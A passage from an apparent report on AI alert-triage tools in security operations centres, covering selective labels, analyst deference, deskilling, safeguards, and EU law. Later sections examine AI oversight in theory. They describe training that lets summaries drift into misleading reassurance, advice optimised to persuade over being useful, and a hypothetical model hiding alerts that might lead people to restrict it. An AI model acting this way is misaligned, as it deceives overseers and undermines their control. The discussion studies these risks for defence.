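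Weighting the finds also corrects for uneven review, without discarding any of them. Here, that means dividing attacks found by alerts reviewed, which gives 10% for both 6/60 and 2/20. Anyone assessing a tool that learns from past cases can ask whether it records how often people looked as well as what they found.

Information from outside the loop also helps. In the policing model, residents report crimes regardless of where the officer is. Ensign and colleagues stress that these reports can't remove the distortion entirely, but they can remove most of it. If reports count as much as the officer's finds and both reflect the true crime rates, their formula gives the 10% area 46.4% of visits, close to the correct 47.6%. A SOC gets similar reports from employees who notice something odd or from a bank that queries a payment. But some attacks are more likely to be noticed than others, and Ensign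 and colleagues warn that their correction may fail when the data don't reflect the true rates.

### Why more of the same data doesn't help

Dividing the number of problems found by the number of alerts reviewed gives a reliable overall rate only if the reviewed alerts are typical of the unreviewed ones. They usually aren't, because a score or an analyst's hunch determined which alerts people read. This is the selective-labels problem, which Lakkaraju and colleagues described in 2017 in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant, so the known outcomes depend on the judges' own choices.

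For alerts, let *Y*\* be 1 if an alert comes from an attack and 0 if it doesn't, and let *Z* be 1 if someone reviews it and 0 if nobody does. If the software files unread alerts as harmless, the record holds

*Y* = *Z* × *Y*\*

An unread attack and a harmless alert both go down as 0, and a tool that trains on *Y* learns to treat them alike.

Leaving unread alerts blank is better, but it doesn't show how many of them are attacks. Suppose a SOC gets 10,000 alerts of one type in a month, reads 1,000 and finds 20 attacks. The overall attack rate could be anywhere from 0.2%, if none of the 9,000 unread alerts is an attack, to 90.2%, if all of them are. The higher figure is implausible, but the records alone don't rule it out. After ten such months, the SOC has read 10,000 of 100,000 alerts and found 200 attacks, and the range is still 0.2% to 90.2%. If the SOC then read a random sample of 300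 unread alerts and found no attacks, the top of the range would fall to about 1.1%.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the usual statistical methods of adjusting for selection need every case to have some chance of being selected. An alert below a fixed cut-off has no chance, so any model prediction about it is an extrapolation from different alerts.

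The methods also assume that the recorded facts explain why people chose the cases they did. An analyst may open the payroll login alert because she passed the clerk in the corridor that morning, which no log will show. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact estimates by assuming that neither problem arises. Without those assumptions, it gives partial answers, and only for certain ways of scoring errors.

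The problem affects tests of new tools as well as their training. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that the data used to evaluate a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve. If a vendor tests an update against last year's closed alerts, a version that repeats last year's mistakes will score well.

### From deference to less review

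In the phishing trial, analysts tended to agree with the agent's "harmless" verdicts, even wrong ones. Bono therefore concludes that there is little benefit in showing analysts the emails the agent judges harmless, an argument that could speed up the shift of initiative to the tool.

The trial's figures give a rough estimate of how long reading those emails would take. Suppose users report 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious, and the agent catches 80% of attacks and is right 80% of the time when it labels an email malicious. It labels 880 emails harmless, and 24 of those are attacks. Analysts who read all 880 would catch about 13 of the 24 if they saw the labels and about 20 if they didn't. At the trial's reading speeds, reading them would take about 26 hours with the labels and 35 without. (Bono's table gives the speeds in seconds, but he presumably means minutes, since nobody could examine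 an email's files in two seconds.) Either way, the SOC spends about two hours per attack caught, and it may well have better uses for the time.

This is a reasonable argument for closing the emails, and it depends on how many mistakes the agent makes and how much work it takes to find them. The argument from agreement is much weaker, because analysts can agree with a bad tool as readily as with a good one. If a worse agent had the same reputation as the one in the trial, analysts would probably clear its missed attacks just as often, and the argument would favour closing its emails unread too. It would also favour removing human checks more strongly as people checked less carefully. Some of the deference also came from the label or the queue order, and a SOC can hide the label or shuffle the queue and still have analysts read the emails.

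Bono considers the share of attacks the agent catches as well as agreement, and says the benefit of closing emails rises with that share. But the share has to be estimated from something other than the analysts' agreement, and the estimate has to be kept up to date.

In breast screening, AI has reduced the amount of human review, while a separate measure checked for missed cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading of their scans or to the standard reading by two people. AI support cut the reading workload by 44%. The researchers also counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds and so show what screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives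 no sign that the lighter workload did harm.

A SOC could run a similar count by tracing each compromised account back to any alert or email the tool had closed, alongside unlabelled random reviews. Closing emails unread is sound if those checks keep finding few mistakes, but not if the only evidence is that analysts rarely objected when they still saw the emails. Once analysts stop seeing the emails, the SOC no longer gets even that evidence, yet it may treat next year's low override rate as a reason to close more.

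### Loss of skill

People may also get worse at the work they hand over. The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks through the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, which introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen and used it on some days but not others. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

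That is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). But the study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used AI. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male. The drop remained after adjustment for age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could greatly affect what they found.

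A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of examinations before, 31.5% during and 30.0% after. Six doctors did worse afterwards than before, five did better and two did about the same.

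Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. The trials also used different measures, and some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did few examinations in the last phase. Sánchez classes the evidence of lost skill as a signal, meaning it rests on a single study or a design open to other explanations.

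The Polish study resembles a day when a SOC's tool is down, and the Norwegian study resembles a SOC giving up its tool. Neither matches a SOC whose tool closes all the routine alerts, because the doctors carried out every examination themselves, with or without AI, while analysts who never see routine alerts get no practice with them. This lack of practice might make the loss worse, but comparable measurements of security analysts are lacking.

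SOC staff mostly reported what they expected to happen rather than what they had experienced. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* separates the two, drawing on interviews at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. A few people admitted that they didn't always verify a model's output. One analyst predicted that skills would be lost, and asked how many people can still read a conventional map. One SOC manager predicted how reviews would disappear. The tool works, someone skips a check because that is easier, and skipping becomes a habit until the model is making more and more decisions and "we are not even noticing it".

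In their August position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the broadest claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who supervise AI agents lose the attention and skill that supervision needs, and that training the agents can then make this worse. For example, a tired supervisor approves a plan because it reads well, and the developer counts the approval as a success. Retraining then favours confident summaries that are easy to skim, so the supervisor checks the next plan even less carefully.

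Mitchell and colleagues cite studies for parts of this loop, including reports of developers who treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do. They call the full loop "potential" and don't measure it. They suggest looking for it by tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers show signs of fatigue. A SOC could try this if it saves the tool's explanations and the time analysts spend on each one.

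They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise. This is less convincing for triage tools that only rank alerts, since a ranked queue resembles a page of search results. They also argue that the tools are changing faster than people can adapt, which applies to both agents and triage tools.

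### Where the saved time goes

Triage tools could plausibly give analysts more initiative. If software handles the routine alerts, people have time for threat hunting, which means searching for attacks that have not triggered an alert. The security company Expel says in *The hidden cost of alert fatigue (and how agentic MDR fixes it)* that its analysts concentrate on hunting, complex investigations and high-stakes responses once AI has done the triage. One engineer interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* said that when junior staff took their questions to an AI search tool, senior staff had more time for "more important things".

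Neither source reports hours. The phishing trial did measure time, but analysts with the agent spent their extra minutes on malicious emails that the agent had already picked out. The trial can't show whether analysts would have hunted for threats, because their only task was to work through the queue.

Suppose ten analysts work 400 hours a week, 380 on the queue and 20 on hunting, and a tool cuts the queue work by 40%. That frees 152 hours, and the SOC has at least three ways to use them:

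- Hunting could rise from 20 hours a week to 172.
- At ten minutes each, analysts could read another 912 alerts from the queue.
- The SOC could cut nearly four jobs and leave hunting at 20 hours.

The tool and its accuracy are the same in all three cases, but only the first gives analysts much more say over what the SOC investigates. Because so many alerts go unread, a good part of the time will probably go to the second, which catches more attacks but leaves the tool choosing what gets investigated.

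Hunting also helps correct the tool, provided that someone adds the attacks it finds to the record the tool learns from. Like residents' reports in the policing model, it turns up incidents in places the ranking had neglected. AI can help hunters while leaving them to choose what to look for. Many of the practitioners interviewed valued language models for turning a plain-language question into a SIEM search, though some found that general-purpose models often got the search wrong. A wrong search may return nothing, which a hunter could mistake for evidence that there was no attack.

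A SOC can see how its analysts spend their time by recording whether each investigation began with the tool, an outside report or an analyst's own question. If the share that began with an analyst's question stays flat while the tool saves more time every quarter, the saved time isn't going into hunting.

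## Assigning the right to decide what matters

In the payroll example, a researcher at the vendor set the weight on mail forwarding, the SOC manager's budget determined the cut-off, and whoever filled in a settings page gave analysts ten minutes to veto an action. All three had influenced the case before anyone signed in to the clerk's account. An organisation can decide who should make such choices, or leave them to whoever happens to make them.

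Seven choices largely set the agenda for overseers: the cost ratio *r* (how much worse a missed attack is than a needless review), the cut-off, the ranking weights, the wording of labels, the menu of responses, the default, and model updates, which can change the other six.

### Overseeing a tool through its settings

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* why setting a tool's rules matters more than approving its work case by case. If an AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour, approving every reply would defeat the secretary's purpose, and reviewing its overall behaviour would be too coarse to catch some harms in time. They propose that a person write down the rules, limits and conditions for handing a case over, let the system work, then inspect the results and revise the rules. The person who sets the rules has to answer for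 what follows even if they did nothing wrong, because they had the chance to take precautions.

This philosophical argument is about AI agents, but it also applies well to a cut-off, because nobody sees the alerts that a cut-off closes. Baum and colleagues also list four places where such oversight can fail: specification, translation, compliance and inspection. With a cut-off, the organisation might choose the wrong cost ratio. It might choose the right ratio but apply it to a score that isn't a true probability. An update might stop the tool from applying the setting, or nobody might sample the closed alerts. Different people would have to fix each of these, which is a good reason to name them beforehand.

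### Four possible owners

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct, and the motivation to do the job properly. No candidate meets all four for every setting.

The vendor knows how the model works and sees attacks on many customers. Microsoft's ranking matched the experts' priorities far better than sorting by severity did, so a manager who discards a vendor's weights needs a good reason. But the vendor doesn't know that a particular clerk can change where salaries go, and it may prefer to apply the "suspicious" label broadly if customers blame it mainly for missed attacks. It can also change every customer's settings overnight, and the new settings may be worse.

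The SOC manager knows the organisation's systems and can change a setting the same day. But the manager is also responsible for the backlog and the budget, which makes it tempting to set the cut-off at whatever the current staff can handle. U.S. Bank capped its alerts in this way and continued long after its own tests had found the problem.

Analysts have local knowledge and can act within minutes. But they also have to read dozens of alerts about the same backup server, and an analyst who writes a suppression rule at the end of a night shift may not meet the self-control condition.

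An outside reviewer, such as an internal auditor or a consultant, has no stake in the backlog but knows the least about the network and may take weeks. A reviewer who chose the cut-off would later have to judge their own decision.

### A worked assignment

A hypothetical company has 2,000 employees and eight analysts, who together read 200 alerts a day and spend ten minutes on each. This takes 233 of their 320 working hours a week, and they spend the rest responding to incidents, training and doing maintenance.

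| Choice | Who decides | Knowledge | Incentive | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost ratio | Company's risk committee | Can weigh a payroll breach against other losses | Answers for both breaches and salaries | Yearly, and after a serious attack |
| Cut-off | SOC manager | Knows alert volumes and staffing | Tempted to fit the staffing, so the ratio has to bind | Same day |
| Ranking weights | Vendor, with local changes by the manager | Vendor knows attacks; manager knows which systems matter | Each can check the other's bias | Daily for vendor, weekly for local changes |
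| Label wording | SOC manager, advised by analysts | Analysts know how they read a label | Less reason than the vendor to keep labels broad | Monthly |
| Response menu | Senior analyst | Knows what each action does and breaks | Has to carry the actions out | Same day |
| Default | SOC manager with the head of the affected department | Payroll knows what an outage costs | One fears missed attacks, the other fears outages | Agreed before any incident |
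| Model updates | Vendor builds; SOC manager accepts | Only the SOC can test on its own alerts | Vendor prefers one version for everyone | A few days; hours for urgent fixes |

The outside reviewer checks all of these choices but makes none of them. The reviewer draws the samples of closed alerts, keeps the list of planted attacks and reports to the risk committee.

The risk committee sets the cost ratio because the other four candidates are poorly placed to do so. The vendor doesn't bear the company's losses, the manager would in effect be setting the SOC's own budget, analysts see only part of the cost, and the reviewer needs to stay independent. Suppose the committee decides that a missed attack is 49 times as bad as a needless review. The formula then gives a cut-off of 2%, but the team can read alerts only down to 4%. If 150 alerts a day fall between the two, reading them would take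 175 hours a week, or more than four extra analysts. The committee would answer for the loss if an attack were missed, so it decides whether to pay for the extra analysts or accept a ratio of 24 in writing.

Who decides what matters depends partly on what the vendor sells. Microsoft has tested a way for customers to adjust its ranking weights but hasn't switched it on, and a cloud vendor may update its model without asking customers. A buyer who wants to control updates therefore has to ask for a contract that provides notice of changes, version numbers, a period for testing the new version beside the old one, and a way to return to the old one. If the vendor refuses, the SOC can measure each update only after it has taken effect.

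### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is approval and rollback. Before it takes effect, a change that hides alerts needs a trial run on a saved day of alerts, a second person's approval, a written reason and an expiry date. A change that shows more alerts can take effect at once, although a team that reads 200 alerts a day will miss one for each one added.

Approval is slowest when a SOC most needs it quickly. If a broken rule starts producing 300 alerts an hour at 2 a.m. and the manager who must approve suppressing it arrives at 8, the SOC will have 1,800 extra alerts, which would take nine days to read. The analyst on shift should be able to suppress the rule alone, but the suppression should end after 24 hours unless someone else approves it.

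Rolling back a setting doesn't reopen the alerts it closed. If a bad rule closes 600 alerts in three days, the SOC has to run all 600 through the tool again and read the ones that pass. If the tool learns from past decisions, someone also has to remove those closures from its training data.

A second ranking built on other principles can catch alerts that the first ranks too low. Suppose the company gives 20 of the 200 places on its daily list to the alerts that the second ranking puts highest and the first would have left out. These replace the first ranking's bottom 20, each with a little over a 4% chance of being an attack, so the SOC gives up nearly one attack alert a day. This estimate relies on the first ranking's scores, which the second ranking is meant to check.

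A second ranking helps more when its mistakes differ from the first's. Say the first misses 10% of attacks with its remaining 180 places and the second misses 60% with its 20. Both will miss only 6% of attacks if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% if the second misses everything the first missed. Severity order would therefore be a poor second ranking for Microsoft's customers, because the main score already uses severity. Ranking alerts by which accounts can move money, or by how long ago anyone last read that type of alert, is more likely to find different cases.

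Hours reserved for threat hunting let analysts investigate questions that didn't come from a ranking. For a team of eight, two hours each per week comes to 16 hours, in which the team could have read 96 alerts. The rota should list who hunts and when, because a backlog will always give analysts a reason to skip these hours. Hunters should also choose their question before they look at the queue so that the ranking doesn't influence them, just as analysts in a judge-first comparison decide before they see the tool's verdict.

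A reporting channel that bypasses the tool lets employees, customers and banks reach a person. When customers brought such warnings to 3CX, moderators referred them to the security vendor, so the channel needs someone with the authority to open an investigation. A SOC can also lose its bypass without noticing if it adopts a tool like Microsoft's phishing agent, which filters the emails that employees report and closes those it classifies as harmless. Those emails are one of a company's main sources of human reports. Having staff read all of them again would cancel out the work the agent saves, but the SOC could instead guarantee a person to anyone who reports the same thing twice or who phones.

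Many organisations ask for a reason only when someone overrides the tool, which makes agreeing easier. Asking for a reason whether the analyst agrees or overrides removes that difference. At 30 seconds each, reasons for all 1,400 decisions a week would take nearly 12 hours, and most would soon say only "agree with assessment". Asking for reasons on a random tenth of decisions would take just over an hour. The analyst should name the piece of evidence that settled the case, and the tool should not provide a draft to copy. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes similar devices, called cognitive forcing functions, which are meant to reduce over-reliance by prompting people to reflect on AI advice.

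The table adds up the costs for the invented company.

| Safeguard | Assumption | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Approval and rollback | 10 changes, two people, 15 minutes each | 5 |
| Second ranking | 20 alerts a day | 23 |
| Threat hunting | 2 hours per analyst | 16 |
| Reporting channel | 30 reports, 10 minutes each | 5 |
| Reasons both ways | A tenth of decisions, 30 seconds each | 1 |
| **Total** | | **50 of 320** |

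The 23 hours for the second ranking are existing queue time spent on different alerts, so the extra work is about 27 hours. That is still a lot for a team that already can't read every alert. A SOC that doesn't have time for the full set could start with approvals and sampled reasons, which together take six hours.

The evidence for these safeguards is mostly indirect. The data-annotation experiment supports keeping overrides easy, and the policing model supports a channel for outside reports, but a SOC cannot use either to estimate how many more attacks it would catch.

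Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's weaknesses and making sure borderline cases were fair, but also about picking tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Looking for weaknesses and checking samples may suit people better than reviewing everything, provided someone makes sure the chosen cases are useful as well as pleasant.

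### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions. The article therefore requires oversight even when a system only gives advice and a person makes the final decision.

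In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that the duty to address awareness of this bias is awkwardly placed, because it falls on the provider while the bias arises in the organisation that uses the system. The Act does require that organisation to choose competent overseers. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the awareness duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that someone relied too much on a system often requires knowing the right answer. Planted errors would help, because the right answer is known in advance.

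Awareness does little about a cut-off, however, because the analyst has no verdict on the screen to doubt.

Most SOC triage tools probably fall outside these rules. An AI system can be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, or because it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one. The list includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but recital 55, which explains that entry, says that components intended solely for cybersecurity shouldn't count. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which accompanies draft guidelines, gives an out-of-scope example that is very close to a triage tool, a system that monitors an energy grid's communication networks and alerts security staff to possible intrusions. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, reads them the same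 way.

Because of the word "solely", a tool that watches both the grid's computers and its physical operation may be high-risk, and the Commission's examples don't make the boundary clear. One system that detects anomalies in grid data is in scope because it supports decisions about matters such as shutdowns. Another is out of scope because it only helps a human operator, who checks the anomalies. A third, which warns of coming outages, is out of scope partly because it "only enriches the decision-making options" in the control centre. An operator classifying a new tool could reasonably argue that it is in scope or out of it.

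The exclusion in recital 55 also covers only critical infrastructure. Annex III lists other uses, including monitoring employees' behaviour, so a tool that scores staff as possible insider threats needs a separate check.

The product route has been less certain. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports that a Commission document treated AI cybersecurity components in wireless devices as high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, has since narrowed the definition of a safety component. The component must now be intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or its failure must endanger them. A component that only keeps data confidential would be hard to fit into that definition, but one whose failure could injure someone would still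 qualify.

The same amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A triage tool that gets a new model every few months could lose the exemption quickly. The technical standards are also late. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

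A SOC that the rules don't cover can still use Article 14 as a list of questions for a vendor. A product would be a poor purchase, whatever its legal class, if analysts had no way to see its limits, reopen alerts it has closed or stop it.

### The SCHUFA ruling

Under EU data protection law, the issue is instead who made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on this for credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

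Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If only the bank that used a credit score made such a decision, SCHUFA, the German company that produced the score, had no duty under the GDPR to explain how it calculated the score. The bank couldn't explain the score either, because it didn't have the information. The German court that referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice called this a gap in legal protection.

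The CJEU agreed that treating scoring as mere preparation risked allowing Article 22 to be circumvented. It noted that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", in a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The National Law Review explains that the court rejected SCHUFA's argument and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the other party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

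A triage vendor that says "the analyst decides" makes much the same argument as SCHUFA. The secrecy is similar too. Customers who can't see Microsoft's ranking weights can't fully explain why one incident outranks another. But the ruling was about credit and contracts, and applying it to a triage tool would require several further steps.

The tool would have to process personal data, which a record of the clerk's sign-ins almost certainly is. The outcome would also have to affect someone seriously, and most alerts would fail this part of the test. Locking the clerk out for ten minutes probably wouldn't qualify, but suspending an employee or blocking a customer's account for a month might.

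It also matters how strongly the analysts rely on the tool. The university's analysts kept the Companion's verdict on 67% of tickets, well short of "almost all cases". A team that overrode 2% of verdicts would look much closer to the banks. A low override rate alone wouldn't establish how much analysts rely on the tool, but a SOC that has measured how its analysts decide without it could show this.

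A decision that falls under Article 22 can still be lawful. The GDPR allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and national or EU laws with suitable safeguards. Recital 71 mentions fraud monitoring and the security of a service among the purposes such a law may serve. Article 22 protects the person the decision is about, here the clerk, so it gives the analyst no right to a better-designed queue.

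### The risk of inconsistency and delay

Giving people more control over a tool can bring back the problems the tool was meant to solve. Most of the bail judges who overrode their algorithm did worse than it did, and a SOC manager could likewise do harm by lowering the cut-off for foreign sign-ins after every scare in the news. Decisions made by committee also take time, and an attacker who is already inside a network can do damage during the delay.

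This objection is strongest against requiring approval for individual cases. It is weaker against control over settings, because a single cut-off can be applied to every alert instantly. The cut-off should also be more consistent than eight analysts judging alerts at different points in their shifts. Baum and colleagues make speed part of their case for setting rules beforehand.

Settings can still be inconsistent across teams. If one office closes alerts below 2% and another closes them below 4%, an alert with a 3% chance of being an attack reaches an analyst only in the first. That may be right if the first office runs payroll and the second runs a canteen website. It is harder to defend if the two offices do the same work and differ only in team size, so the assignment above has one committee set the ratio for the whole company.

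Local changes can also make a good ranking worse. The company could limit them to a fixed range, as Microsoft does in its unused feature, and test each one on past incidents with known outcomes. A change made following a scare could expire after two weeks unless the test supports it.

Baum and colleagues also warn that their own proposal could create an illusion of control. A risk committee could approve a cost ratio every January without ever learning whether the tool follows it. The reviewer's report should therefore compare the committee's ratio with the one implied by the samples of closed alerts. If the committee chose 49 and reviewers find that 4 in 100 alerts just below the cut-off are attacks, the tool is actually applying a ratio of 24.

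## Whether a tool that cannot act leaves decisions with people

A company that has assigned every cut-off and default may still hope for a simpler guarantee that people make the decisions, namely that the tool can't act on the network. The most developed version of this argument comes from work on AI systems far more capable than an alert filter.

### The case for tools that only propose

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that developers could build very capable AI as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text or proposing a design, rather than as a single agent with its own goals. Together, the services could do anything a general agent could, including research on better AI. People would say what they want, look at the options and choose.

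Drexler thinks people would lose little by continuing to make the decisions themselves, because an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Speed matters when launching a defensive missile or trading shares, and he expects software to control many such actions directly. But strategy usually allows time for thought, and a strategy that people approve in advance can include an instant response. He thinks leaders who handed over high-level decisions would take on increasing risks and gain less and less from doing so.

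He applies the same reasoning to defence. If people already have first-rate advisory and security services when someone builds a dangerous agent, they can use those services to limit the danger. In *Security without dystopia*, Drexler (2024) adds that institutions can agree beforehand on what information a security system may reveal, and can withdraw its permissions.

In a security operations center, separate services would filter, group and explain alerts and draft responses, while the company decided what to protect and analysts decided what to do. This has an advantage over an agent that acts, because a bad proposal, such as disconnecting the payroll department, does nothing until a person accepts it. The advantage disappears when the tool closes alerts before anyone reads them, since no person has to approve the closure.

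### How advice affects the world without a plan

If an analyst disables a payroll account because an incident with an alarming summary reached the top of the queue, the software that ranked the incident first and wrote the summary has affected the account, even though it has no permission to change it. Similarly, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that an AI system isolated from everything except the questions it answers can still affect the world through its answers.

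Training can make this influence systematic. Suppose a vendor scores summaries by how often analysts close the case within five minutes, and tries both of the earlier truthful summaries on logins like the payroll clerk's. Analysts close 60% of cases that quickly with the alarming wording and 75% with the reassuring wording, which leaves out the forwarded mail.

Each week, the software multiplies each wording's share of the summaries by its closure rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. This multiplies the odds in favour of the reassuring wording by 75/60, or 1.25, each week. If the two wordings start with equal shares, the odds after ten weeks are 1.25¹⁰, or about 9.3 to 1, so about 90% of summaries leave out the forwarded mail.

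The software reassures analysts because it repeats wording that scored well. Nobody instructed it to reassure them, and it doesn't need a model of what an analyst is. This feedback loop comes from how people react to the wording, whereas the loops in alert data come from where people look.

Drexler anticipated the problem. He distinguishes advice optimised to produce results from advice optimised to produce results on condition that the client accepts it. Let *a* be the chance that an analyst accepts a proposal and *v* the value of the outcome if they do, with a refusal worth nothing. Optimising for results means maximising *av*, while optimising on condition of acceptance means maximising *v* alone. These numbers are invented:

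| Proposal | *a* | *v* | *av* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the password, described plainly | 50% | 10 | 5.0 |
| Disable the account, described alarmingly | 80% | 7 | 5.6 |

Optimising for results selects the worse response because its description is more persuasive. A more persuasive description does not raise the score under *v*, and optimising for *v* selects the better response.

This remedy is hard to apply to ordinary records because they contain the results of accepted proposals, and analysts may accept some proposals only in easy cases. If vague wording leads analysts to reject everything except obvious attacks, the average result of accepted proposals improves even though the advice hasn't. Reviewers would have to judge what each proposal would have achieved, whether or not the analyst accepted it.

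Drexler also warns that competition may favour systems that manipulate people, because the most popular adviser may not be the most useful.

### Four sources of steering

A tool can steer analysts badly for quite different reasons, and each calls for different evidence.

| Source | In the payroll case | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error | Old travel records make the login look normal | The mistakes serve nobody's interest and stop when someone corrects the records |
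| A vendor's interest | The tool ranks alerts from a rival's product too low | The rank changes when testers put another vendor's name on the same alert, or internal documents show the motive |
| A training measure | The summary omits the forwarded mail because analysts then close the case sooner | The omission becomes more common as the vendor trains on closures, and rarer after retraining on another measure |
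| A model's own aims | The model hides alerts that might lead people to restrict it | The model pushes towards the same end across unrelated tasks and measures, especially when it has reason to think nobody is checking |

A vendor's interest and the measure used in training can steer a tool together. For example, a vendor may train its tool on closed cases because customers pay for a short queue. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that a lack of ambition doesn't make an AI agent neutral, because the agent is still an instrument of whoever sets its objective, its permitted actions and the data it relies on.

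Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, compared how Meta's Llama handled business decisions before and after alignment training, to isolate the training's effect. In alignment training, a vendor adjusts a model towards values such as safety and honesty. The training made Llama much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to, and it changed which groups' interests the model put first. This is evidence that the vendor set the model's values, but not that it did so to serve its own interests.

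The security evidence is mostly about error. Canale and Tsegai and colleagues counted mistakes, while Bono introduced them deliberately. The secret weights in Microsoft's ranking could reflect a vendor's interest, but the published results don't show that they do. A tool that learns from analysts' verdicts could drift towards whatever gets a quick verdict, but field evidence of this in a SOC is lacking. None of these studies tested whether a model had aims of its own, and all their results can be explained without assuming that one did.

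### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A boss can overrule a subordinate, but a boss who knows little about the options will usually approve the subordinate's proposal, because choosing blindly could be worse. The subordinate then has real authority, although the boss still has the right to decide.

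In their model, the boss learns enough to judge the options with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. The boss's favourite option is worth *B* to the boss, and the subordinate's favourite is worth *αB* on average, so *α* measures how well their priorities match. If neither knows enough, nothing happens. Leaving out the cost of investigating, the boss can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

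Let the analyst be the boss and the tool the subordinate, with *B* = 10 and *e* = 0.9.

| | Analyst informed in 50% of cases | Analyst informed in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the tool effectively decides | 45% | 81% |
| Value if priorities match fully (*α* = 1) | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Value if they match well (*α* = 0.8) | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| Value if they match badly (*α* = 0.2) | 5.9 | 2.6 |

The analyst may overrule the tool in every case, so an organisation chart would be the same in both columns. Losing real authority reduces the value only a little when the tool's priorities are right, but by more than half when they are badly wrong. An analyst who knows too little to judge the options will also find it hard to tell whether the tool's priorities are right.

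The analyst here doesn't know the best response, unlike the one in the proposal-power model, who knew it but had to settle for another. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency both push a boss towards approving proposals with little or no checking, and both are common in a SOC. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) adds that people may defer to an AI system simply because they believe it is more capable, whether or not it is.

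In the economists' model, a boss who checks too much discourages the subordinate from looking for good options. Baum and colleagues point out that this kind of theory assumes an agent with interests of its own, and they don't carry that assumption over to AI. A triage tool has no motivation to lose when analysts overrule it, so a SOC can check as much as its staff have time for. But a manager can ask an employee whether they see why something matters, and correct a misunderstanding. Baum and colleagues doubt that conversation will reliably correct an AI agent, which is part of their case for setting rules beforehand.

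Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by how often bosses overrule subordinates. They warn that this count needs correcting, because subordinates stop proposing what they know the boss will reject. If a vendor trains a tool on accepted proposals, people could overrule it less often for the same reason, even if its advice got no better.

### What research on oracle AI adds

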